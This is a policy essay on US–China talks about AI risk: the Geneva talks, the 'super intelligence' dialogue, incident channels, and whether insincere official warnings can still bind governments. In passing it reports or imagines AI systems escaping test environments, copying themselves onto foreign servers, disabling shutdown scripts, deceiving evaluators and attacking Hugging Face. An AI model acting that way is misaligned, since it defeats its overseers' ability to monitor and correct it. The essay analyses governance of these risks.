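The H200 licences pose the same problem for Washington. The administration's main reason for not slowing down is that China might overtake the United States, yet it was prepared to sell ten Chinese companies up to 750,000 chips that are better for training than anything China makes. Kessler in effect replied that sales would keep Chinese companies tied to American technology. Beijing's reluctance to let the chips in suggests that its officials also see a danger of dependence. The sale may have been a competitive move, but Washington did not have to make it, and it offered China more computing power without setting any terms on control of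 AI.

Both choices weaken a government's excuse that its rival leaves it no alternative, though neither proves that its fear is false. For open weights, a government could easily make that excuse more credible by letting companies keep publishing models, but only after testing whether each one deceives its evaluators or tries to leave its test environment. Most models would presumably pass, and their makers would lose a few weeks at most. If Beijing's talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai lead to a rule, requiring such a test would be better evidence of concern than banning foreign users.

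## What have US–China talks revealed?

Private talks are a useful check on officials' public warnings, because in private they have no voters or foreign customers to impress. In 2024, China's negotiators reportedly seemed much less worried about runaway AI than China's public statements suggested. In September 2026, Trump publicly rejected measures to slow AI even as his officials arranged an emergency channel with Beijing.

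What officials say in private can mislead too. Admitting fear weakens a negotiator's position, so frightened officials might try to sound relaxed. And outsiders know what happened in these talks only because someone who was there chose to tell them.

### Geneva, 2024

Biden and Xi held their countries' first high-level talks on the dangers of AI in Woodside, California, in November 2023. According to the Los Angeles Times, Xi and his foreign minister seemed genuinely to want an emergency line between the two capitals, and they authorised further talks, which took place in Geneva in May 2024. A large American delegation arrived with high hopes. Four people who attended told the newspaper that the Chinese side treated losing control of AI as a largely theoretical worry and soon turned the conversation to export controls.

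The newspaper does not name its four sources or say which side they were on, though they were probably American, since they described American hopes and disappointment. China's foreign ministry said in a short summary at the time that the two sides had discussed AI's risks and that China had objected to American restrictions on its AI industry. This supports what the newspaper reported about export controls but neither confirms nor contradicts what it reported about runaway AI.

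Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, gave the Los Angeles Times two explanations for the Chinese response. He said Beijing naturally sees any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap", which is a reasonable suspicion for the country that is behind. He also said Chinese officials were less convinced than Americans that artificial general intelligence was coming and wanted to spread AI through the economy, so losing control of AI seemed "a bit abstract" to them.

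Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts that Beijing was so uninterested in advanced AI or so ignorant of its risks. He points out that Chinese technologists follow American AI closely, and he thinks China trails because it lacks computing power, not because it chose a different goal. China may also gain from seeming detached. The newspaper notes that in earlier negotiations, such as those over joining the World Trade Organization, Beijing stressed how far behind it was and won concessions that Washington later regretted.

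Remler's evidence is mostly about technologists, who may have been more worried than the officials sent to Geneva. TC260's first framework, published four months after the talks, warned of AI seizing control. Some Chinese experts therefore already took the danger seriously when the delegation reportedly dismissed it, but the state as a whole may not have.

The Geneva account should lower an observer's confidence that China's public warnings of that period were sincere. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of governments that feared losing control of AI would dismiss the subject in private to protect their bargaining position, compared with 80% of governments that did not fear it. An observer who initially saw a 50% chance that China feared losing control should then lower that estimate to about 27%. A speech could not justify so large a change, but the drop should be smaller if the four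 attendees may have exaggerated. The account is also evidence only about 2024, when Chinese models were further from the frontier and none was publicly known to have broken out of a test environment.

### The nuclear understanding and the Beijing summit

In November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Peru and agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both the White House and China's official summary reported this understanding. Some reports describe it more broadly, as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, which also includes the sensors and communications that warn of an attack. Under the narrower wording, AI could still analyse radar data and warn a president of incoming missiles, as long as a person decided whether to fire.

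Sullivan called the understanding "a breaking of the seal". The understanding shows that Beijing would accept a limit on AI if it applied equally to both countries and did not affect access to chips. But neither government wanted a machine to start a nuclear war, so both gave up very little by agreeing. The understanding is therefore weak evidence that either feared losing control of AI more generally.

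Sullivan says he told Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue, but they took a more laissez-faire view and "didn't seem particularly interested". He is their political opponent, but Vance's speech in Paris a few weeks later fits his account.

The administration's interest returned in spring 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in both countries. Before Trump's state visit to Beijing in May, American and Chinese officials discussed reviving the idea of an emergency channel. A senior American official told reporters that its form and formality were "yet to be determined". Aalok Mehta of CSIS, a Washington think tank, told the Los Angeles Times that almost no American policymakers favoured formal talks with China on governing AI, because they saw a winner-take-all race.

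It is hard to tell what the Beijing summit itself achieved on AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* lists better communication about AI risks among the results of the May and September summits together. The leaders agreed to set up a channel in September.

### Two versions of the September deal

A few days before Xi visited Washington in late September, the two governments held what China's commerce ministry called their first dialogue on AI, as part of their eighth round of trade talks, according to Yicai's *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下 双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). The ministry evidently didn't count the Geneva talks, perhaps because they belonged to a different series. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent and vice premier He Lifeng led the dialogue. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that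 the American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026) lists runaway agents among the main risks on which the two sides hoped to reach a common view.

The governments then published separate accounts of what the leaders had agreed. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| | White House, 25 September | China's State Council, 26 September |
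|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its "establishment" |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The two sides' commitments are nearly identical, and their obvious disagreement is over what to call the technology. The White House said both sides had agreed on "super intelligence" (SI). China politely avoided adopting the term. Its text does not use it, and Reuters reported that Beijing said it valued Washington's use of it. The US administration uses "SI" for all AI, although the name makes the dialogue sound as if it were about the most extreme danger.

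Neither government said what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, wrote soon afterwards that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

Putting AI into the trade talks has advantages, because the two teams already meet often and Bessent and He can reach their leaders. But the teams also bargain over tariffs and technology, so either government can offer progress on AI safety as a reward or withhold it as a punishment. Bessent's department helped write the November rule against Chinese use of rented American chips, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. A Chinese official who suspected a trap in Geneva would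 have had more reason to suspect one in this arrangement.

### Did the November exchange take place?

Chinese hopes for the next exchange were more specific than the official texts. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, spoke to a person involved on the Chinese negotiating side, who said the September talks had been short of time and that the two countries planned to deal with specific problems in November. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* goes on to suggest three topics:

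- how to classify and grade AI risks, including which kinds of model behaviour count as serious loss of control;
- which incidents each country must report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if it doesn't;
- how to give China a full part in discussions of AI and let more countries be heard.

The third topic matches the positioning familiar from China's speeches. The second is harder to explain as positioning, since it would require China to report its own companies' failures to its main rival. It also differs greatly from the attitude the Americans reportedly met in Geneva. But the article doesn't make clear how much of the list came from the negotiator, and a state-linked account publishes with an audience in mind. The list is therefore better evidence of what Beijing was willing to appear to want than of what its officials asked for in the talks.

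Bessent described the American aims in New York on 10 November. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as expecting to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command". Two days later, a China Daily editorial welcomed the dialogue but said Washington contradicted itself by promoting AI cooperation while restricting technology exports to China. Beijing had made the same complaint at Geneva, but no longer used it to avoid discussing AI risk.

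The exchange was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. As of 4 December, there was no known public report that it had taken place, so any outcome is also unknown. The teams may have met quietly or postponed the meeting.

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, at a meeting that Bessent had said would advance the dialogue. China promised more cooperation on AI in its account of the meeting, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. In a caption published five days later, Caixin still described the next dialogue as set for November, which suggests that its editors did not think the summit had replaced that dialogue. The accompanying essay, Abiri (2026), *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, proposes that the two countries next discuss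 what developers must do before they release a system.

A delay would be weak evidence of how much either government fears losing control of AI. The new chip rule, China's threat of countermeasures and the Nvidia scandal had strained relations that month, so a worried government might have postponed the talks as readily as an indifferent one.

In Shenzhen, Trump seems to have been more cautious about AI in private than in public. Mint cites a Fox News report in which he said he had talked to Xi about AI and both wanted regulations. On the same day, he told APEC leaders that he opposed any "globalist regulation". These positions would be consistent if he wanted only national rules, but his administration had spent much of the year resisting those too.

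### An understanding that nobody wrote down

The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said on CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of the agreement. In one, people should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". In the other, no "major military operation" should start without a human being involved. The first would cover a drone choosing between two targets, while the second might not if a general had already approved the attack.

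TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would check compliance. The Chinese account does not mention the understanding. Xi told Trump that the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control", according to Xinhua's report, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Czech site Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports that China's foreign ministry used similar general wording and specified no limits on military systems.

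Xi may have agreed to exactly what Bessent described, or he may have repeated his usual phrase about human control, which Bessent then presented as a more concrete commitment after a trip with few other results to announce. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to help them make decisions faster than an enemy can. That would give Beijing a reason to avoid precise written limits, and the Pentagon presumably has the same reason.

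The nuclear understanding was also voluntary, but both governments published it, so a leader who abandoned it would have to contradict his country's words. If China ignored the 2026 understanding, Beijing could say that Bessent had misremembered. China therefore risks almost nothing by agreeing to it, which makes it a weak signal of sincerity. The United States risks only slightly more, since a cabinet member has described it on television.

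### What would make the incident channel costly?

Agreeing to set up a channel also demands little of a government, so it is weak evidence of sincerity. The evidence is stronger if the government has to give something up to make the channel work. Paul Triolo, who follows Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. He said they would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other of incidents, and would probably need technical staff dedicated to the job.

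| Requirement | What a government would give up | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic duty to report | Its developers' freedom to keep an escape quiet | No national rule specific to loss of control in either country |
| Agreed threshold | The chance to decide afterwards that an incident did not count | No published definition |
| Named staff | Salaries every year, and scarce experts | No public announcement of who would staff it |
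| Actual notifications | Secrets and prestige, to its main rival | None publicly known |

The domestic duty to report comes first because a government can't pass on what it doesn't know. In its report on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI says it discovered on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its agents were probably responsible. Even with a strict duty and a working channel, the US government could not have explained the attack while it was happening. Although California cannot speak for the US government in a crisis, it already requires some reports, and Jerry McNerney, a state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that it could start building trust and a framework for cooperation while Washington moved slowly.

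The threshold the two governments choose would show which danger worries them. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an autonomous agent that gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An agent that escaped from a laboratory and copied itself onto foreign servers without damaging anything would meet Triolo's test but might fail Chan's, although it is the clearest example of losing control. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, would separate accidents during research from deliberate attacks with AI. A channel that covered only deliberate attacks would address misuse rather than loss of control.

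Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank linked to China's security ministry, has proposed that the two countries agree on shared terms for AI risk. The threshold for reporting incidents depends on such an agreement because TC260 uses *shikong* ("loss of control") so loosely. If Chinese officials reported every case that fits the word, the Americans would soon stop reading the reports. But either government could hide a serious escape without technically breaking its promise to report if each chose its own meaning.

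Assigning staff to an AI channel would be a smaller but continuing sacrifice, and those staff would need counterparts to talk to. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy argue in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that Washington and Beijing need to get used to talking before an emergency. Their armed forces already do something like this. In November, defence officials spent two days in Washington on crisis communications, and another working group met in Shanghai to discuss unsafe encounters between the two militaries, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Those groups have names, dates and agendas that outsiders can follow. But the militaries have been slow to finish a memorandum on preventing accidents, so the AI channel could easily take years to become routine.

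An actual notification would be the best evidence of the four, but its value would depend on why a government sent it. Suppose an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power station. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how Washington would convince Beijing in such a case that the break-in was not a deliberate attack. Washington would want to call at once to avoid retaliation, whether or not it feared losing control of AI in general.

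A report about an escape that the other country had not noticed would be much more informative. If a Moonshot model got out of the company's own test environment and Chinese officials told the Americans how, they would expose a national champion's failure and perhaps its methods, which a government that wanted only prestige would not do. Triolo says how long the channel lasts will depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information, and he must mean information like this. The first few reports would probably be about minor incidents, which would let each government see whether the other used them to fix its own systems or to embarrass a competitor.

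## Can insincere warnings still constrain a government?

A government that warned about AI only to look responsible could still find the warning hard to drop, because other people can quote it. *Rhetorical entrapment* occurs when a government says something for strategic reasons and others then hold it to its words. This has happened to democracies and, much more slowly, to the Soviet Union, but it has not yet clearly happened to Washington or Beijing over AI. American critics can complain freely but have few promises to cite, while Xi has said something closer to a promise in a country where few people can hold him to it.

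### How Western Europe talked itself into expanding

In the early 1990s, only three of the European Community's twelve members (Britain, Denmark and Germany) wanted an early, firm commitment to admit the former communist countries. Spain and Portugal feared losing farm and regional aid, and France feared that power would shift towards Germany. The applicants had little leverage because most did 40% to 65% of their trade with the Community, while they accounted for no more than about 5% of its members' external trade. Yet in March 1998 the Community, by then the European Union, opened the accession process with ten of them. In *The Community Trap* (2001), Schimmelfennig attributes this to the members' past statements.

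During the Cold War, Western European leaders regularly said that their community was open to the whole continent, and its founding treaty gave "any European state" the right to apply. They risked nothing by saying so, because communist governments were not going to apply. After the Berlin Wall fell, the leaders declared at Strasbourg in December 1989 that they still wanted to overcome "the divisions of Europe".

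The new governments in the east treated these statements as a promise of membership. They pointed out that Spain and Portugal had been let in for political reasons, despite their economic problems. They also had allies inside the Community. Jacques Delors, the president of its executive, criticised members for making "fine speeches with a sob in your voice on Sunday" and opposing trade concessions on Monday.

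Reluctant governments could not reject the principle without admitting they had never meant it. François Mitterrand, the French president, found his position morally awkward, according to an adviser's memoirs. In 1991 France signed treaties with Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia that supported their hopes of joining, and Hungary's prime minister promptly said he had "confidence in the French President's word".

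Each step was hard to refuse because it was small. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reluctant government rates the harm from admitting new members at 10, and that each public endorsement adds 3 to the embarrassment of refusing later. An endorsement does no immediate harm, so the government gives one whenever asked. After four endorsements, the embarrassment of refusing would be 12, more than the harm from admitting the new members, so the government does better to give in.

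The reluctant members gave in without changing their minds, and fought hard over minor trade concessions instead. Schimmelfennig acknowledges that he has no direct evidence that embarrassment drove the decision. His main evidence is that governments never voiced their objections, but they may also have kept quiet because they expected enlargement to be many years away.

Later events suggest that the trap often fails. Leuffen, Dimitrova and colleagues (2024), in *Rhetorical action in a liberal international order in crisis*, note that some scholars always disputed the claim that self-interest could not explain enlargement. They also describe how little the EU did to fulfil a promise it made to the Western Balkans in 2003. North Macedonia reformed extensively and still met vetoes from individual members. One contributor, Ulrich Sedelmeier, compared vetoes against applicants to the EU and NATO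 and found that the theory predicts well only where members feel bound by the group's norms.

### Cornering an opponent without persuading him

Ronald Krebs and Patrick Jackson's *Twisting tongues and twisting arms* (2007) describes a harsher process, *rhetorical coercion*. In their model, a challenger describes a situation and says what ought to follow from it. The opponent can dispute the description or the conclusion, but only with arguments the public would accept. If they have none, they must give way, whatever they privately think.

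Krebs and Jackson's test case is the Druze, an Arabic-speaking minority whose men serve in Israel's army. Druze leaders argued that citizens who share the burden of defence deserve equal rights. Israeli politicians struggled to answer because they had long praised military service as the mark of a good citizen. Krebs and Jackson consider questions about speakers' motives unanswerable, so they advise researchers to study instead what people say, in what contexts and to whom.

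A warning about AI constrains a government less than a promise does, because most official warnings describe a danger without saying what should be done about it. An official can admit that AI is dangerous and still refuse to slow down, as China's foreign ministry and Trump both did in late 2026.

Even so, speaking in public can limit what a selfish person may ask for. *Arguing and Bargaining in Two Constituent Assemblies* (Elster 2000) compares the American constitutional convention of 1787 with the French assembly of 1789 to 1791. Delegates who wanted something for themselves had to argue as if for the common good, which made their crudest demands hard to defend. Elster calls this "the civilizing force of hypocrisy". The Americans met behind closed doors and the French before spectators, and he finds that an audience encourages appeals to principle. The effect may be weaker for officials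 who speak in Shanghai or Davos, because they can leave the next day, while Elster's delegates had to keep facing the same colleagues.

The Soviet Union is a closer parallel to China. *The Helsinki Effect* (2001), by the political scientist Daniel Thomas, traces what happened after 35 states signed the Helsinki Final Act in August 1975. Moscow wanted the West to accept Europe's post-war borders, and in return it put up with human rights passages that were not legally binding. Soviet newspapers printed the text. Within a year, the physicist Yuri Orlov and other dissidents had founded a group in Moscow to record violations, and Czechoslovak dissidents soon cited the same commitments in their manifesto, Charter 77. Follow-up conferences, starting in Belgrade in 1977, gave Western governments regular occasions to raise the dissidents' cases.

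The Soviet authorities imprisoned Orlov, and by 1982 arrests had forced the Moscow group to disband. Thomas nevertheless argues that the Final Act gave opposition movements a common cause, influenced reformers in Moscow and contributed to the fall of communist rule in 1989. Economic failure and Mikhail Gorbachev's own convictions also played a part, so the Final Act's influence is hard to measure. Any effect it had took more than ten years and depended on people willing to go to prison.

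### Who would punish a broken promise?

An *audience cost* is the political damage a leader suffers for publicly going back on a commitment. James Fearon described the idea in a 1994 article on international crises. A leader who makes a public threat and then backs down may look weak or incompetent to his own citizens. The potential damage grows as he escalates, so a leader who keeps escalating shows that he may really fight. Fearon suggested that democracies can send this signal more easily because voters can remove the leader.

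Jessica Weeks disputed that advantage in 2008. She argued that an autocrat can also face audience costs if powerful insiders can act together against him, if they disapprove of backing down, and if foreigners can see that they might punish him. In her data on military disputes, democracies had no significant advantage over most autocracies. The exceptions included regimes where one man controls the careers of everyone who might remove him.

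China fit her argument better when she made it than it does today. At the time, its leaders shared power and stepped down on a fairly regular schedule. The legislature abolished the presidential term limit in 2018, and Xi has since begun a third term with allies around him. The Party elite would struggle to remove him even for a serious failure, so it is unlikely to do so for neglecting a promise about AI.

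In 2013 Jessica Chen Weiss identified another source of pressure in China, nationalist protest. After American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, Beijing allowed large demonstrations, which showed Washington that a quick concession would be dangerous for the Chinese government at home. When a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane in 2001, the government kept protesters off the streets and signalled that it wanted to settle. This mechanism needs an issue that people would protest about, and a Chinese leader who let a company skip testing an AI system for deception would not face protests.

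Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking his word to a foreign adversary, especially if doing so seemed to benefit the United States. Voters might react differently to a promise to keep AI under control, because keeping it would protect them too.

Most of this research is about threats of war, but leaders can also suffer politically for retreating from a domestic policy. Widmaier and Grube describe how Kevin Rudd, who became Australia's prime minister in 2007, called climate change the "great moral challenge of our generation". After opposition in parliament and a disappointing summit in Copenhagen, he postponed his emissions trading scheme, which contributed to his downfall. Rudd had told voters plainly that nothing mattered more, so the delay was easy to attack. Neither Trump nor Xi has ever made control of AI his top priority.

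### Four conditions, applied to AI

Together, these cases suggest that entrapment needs specific wording that the speaker cannot easily redefine, an audience whose approval matters to the speaker, and groups able to cite the text.

| Condition | EU enlargement | Soviet Union after Helsinki | China on AI | United States on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific wording | "Any European state" may apply | Named freedoms, including thought and religion | AI "always under human control", with no test for a breach | Trump: "We have to be careful" |
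| Audience that matters | Fellow members | Western governments | Party leaders; developing countries | Voters, Congress, the president's supporters |
| Groups able to cite it | Applicants, some members, the Commission | Dissidents at great risk; Western governments | Agencies and approved scientists; foreigners | Press, Congress, states, campaigners |
| Redefinition | Difficult | Moscow claimed interference in its internal affairs | Easy; "control" has several meanings | Easy; "bad elements" could be anything |

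China does best on wording, because "always" leaves no room for exceptions. Critics can cite Kimi K3's reported escape in August as an apparent exception. But the foreign governments Xi most wants to impress have little reason to embarrass him. Kenya, for example, is more likely to ask for training places in WAICO's Council than to ask how China keeps Kimi K3 under human control.

Leuffen and colleagues ask whether entrapment can work in countries that are not democracies. Thomas Risse, another contributor, points out that even autocrats have to justify their policies at home and abroad, so others can sometimes expose them. That is a reason to keep quoting Xi, although it is no reason to expect quick results.

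### Why nobody held Trump to Biden's words

The American reversal of 2025 is hard to reconcile with the view that official warnings bind a government. Biden's administration had committed itself in an executive order, at Bletchley and in Harris's London speech, but Trump revoked the order on his first day and suffered no visible consequences. In the invented example above, four endorsements made refusal too embarrassing for a government. A new president who has endorsed nothing does not face that embarrassment, and Trump would have embarrassed himself more by keeping an order he had promised to revoke.

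Some of Biden's policy survived. Legislators kept his computing threshold in later bills, and the Trump administration kept the testing office and planned research on controlling AI. But there is little sign that anyone shamed the administration into this. The threshold was a convenient number, and the office and the research served Trump's own aims. Precise wording can therefore outlast a commitment because other people find it useful, which is different from entrapment.

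California has gone further with SB 53, which requires a large developer to follow its safety framework even if it wrote the framework purely for show. No equivalent law applies to what presidents say about AI.

Trump's administration has since made quotable statements of its own. The most useful is probably the AI Action Plan's admission that engineers poorly understand how frontier models work. Because Trump's own White House published it, Republicans cannot dismiss it as Biden's opinion. Democrats will run the committees in both houses of Congress from January 2027, so they can question his officials about the admission in public hearings. The officials could reply that the plan recommended research and that research is under way, but they would have more trouble explaining a decision to stop that research.

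### From Xi's speech to officials' desks

In China, the pressure on officials to act on a warning comes mainly from their superiors. Party committees study Xi's important speeches, and ministries repeat phrases from them in their own documents, partly to show loyalty and partly because the phrases help them win money and authority. The words usually change little unless superiors assign someone a task, set a deadline or numerical target, and judge officials by the result.

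Air pollution policy went through all of these stages. In September 2013 the State Council, China's cabinet, published an action plan that required the region around Beijing to cut fine-particle pollution by about a quarter by 2017. Provincial governments signed letters accepting responsibility for their targets. Officials closed or moved factories, putting cleaner air ahead of economic growth in at least some places.

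Companies also look for cues in what officials say. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America, who attended the Shanghai conference where Xi spoke, writes in DigiChina's collection that the careful language officials and academics used on stage gave companies guidance, which they will interpret and may gain by following. A company might strengthen its tests before any regulator required it to, but it might equally repeat Xi's phrases in its marketing and change nothing else.

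Chinese officials are now repeating Xi's call to prevent loss of control. TC260 took up his four questions in Framework 3.0 within two months of his speech, and also recommended WAICO, which China had just launched, as an authoritative platform for cooperation. His words clearly get into documents quickly, but that does not show that they have restrained anyone. TC260 would probably have published its yearly edition without the speech.

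A regulator could later base a duty on the same edition's appendix on grading AI risks. Under a task like those in the pollution plan, a named agency would have to ensure that every frontier model passed a shutdown test by a set date, and failures would count against the officials responsible. As of early December 2026, Beijing was not publicly known to have set such a task, and no agency was known to have delayed a model in Xi's name.

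Xi's words may still change arguments inside the government, much as Krebs and Jackson describe. An official at the CAC who wants tests for deception can quote the speech, and no colleague can safely answer that Xi was wrong. But a colleague from the economic planning agency can quote Xi on innovation and AI Plus. EU members reluctant to admit new countries used the same tactic when they replied that enlargement might weaken the existing union, whose strength was also a respected aim. Xi's speech therefore gives cautious officials permission to argue their case but doesn't ensure that they will win.

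### Quoting Beijing from abroad

Foreigners can also collect China's official statements. MIRI keeps a public memo of them, which it updated in October 2026 to include Xi's speech and Framework 3.0. The memo also quotes Premier Li Qiang asking for a global framework "as soon as possible" and includes Beijing's 2023 call for a UN institution. A critic could compare that call with WAICO.

MIRI lists China's promising statements without comparing them with what China has done. Delors's criticism hurt because it set the Sunday speech next to the Monday vote. A similar criticism of China would set "always under human control" next to the rules that let Moonshot publish Kimi K3 without a test for loss of control. MIRI presents its collection as evidence that China wants to coordinate, so the collection probably puts more pressure on Americans who say that Beijing would never agree to limits than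 on Beijing.

The wording of some of the quotations depends on the translation. MIRI quotes ambassador Zhang Jun's 2023 speech from a version by China's mission to the UN, in which humanity needs a "stop button". In the UN's own record, the wording is "pause button". The difference matters because Beijing could pause a project and resume it a week later, which would satisfy a promise to pause but not a promise to stop. MIRI also quotes scientists, but their warnings can't be used to constrain the government because it can say that they were speaking for themselves.

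It also matters who quotes the warnings. When American companies talk about losing control of AI, Chinese state media accuse them of trying to hold China back, and they could accuse an American advocacy group of the same thing. A question from Brazil or Indonesia, both members of WAICO, would be harder to dismiss.

### When warnings wear out

Repeating a warning without acting on it can also do harm. Suppose, for illustration, that AI poses a grave new danger in one year out of ten. If a government warns in every dangerous year but in only a tenth of the safe ones, the chance of real danger after a warning is 53%. If it warns every year, that chance is still 10%, so listeners learn nothing from the warning. Officials who have learned to ignore such warnings may then hesitate when a serious alert arrives.

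Details can prevent some of this, because the phrase "loss of control" alone doesn't show how one year's warning differs from the last. A reader who compares the editions of TC260's framework, for example, can see that a later one added models disabling shutdown scripts.

A government can also gain credit for a warning without acting on it. In the collection by Leuffen and colleagues, Sandra Lavenex uses the term "organised hypocrisy" for European refugee policy, in which governments profess human rights but treat refugees from outside Europe according to strategic interests. She thinks this undermines the norms themselves. On that view, hypocrisy can weaken a standard instead of constraining those who profess it.

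AI policy offers the same temptation. Someone who heard China's foreign ministry promote Framework 3.0 in September, without knowing that it is voluntary, might have concluded that Beijing had the problem under control. In Washington, a member of Congress who would rather not vote on AI can say that the companies have already signed the White House Accord.
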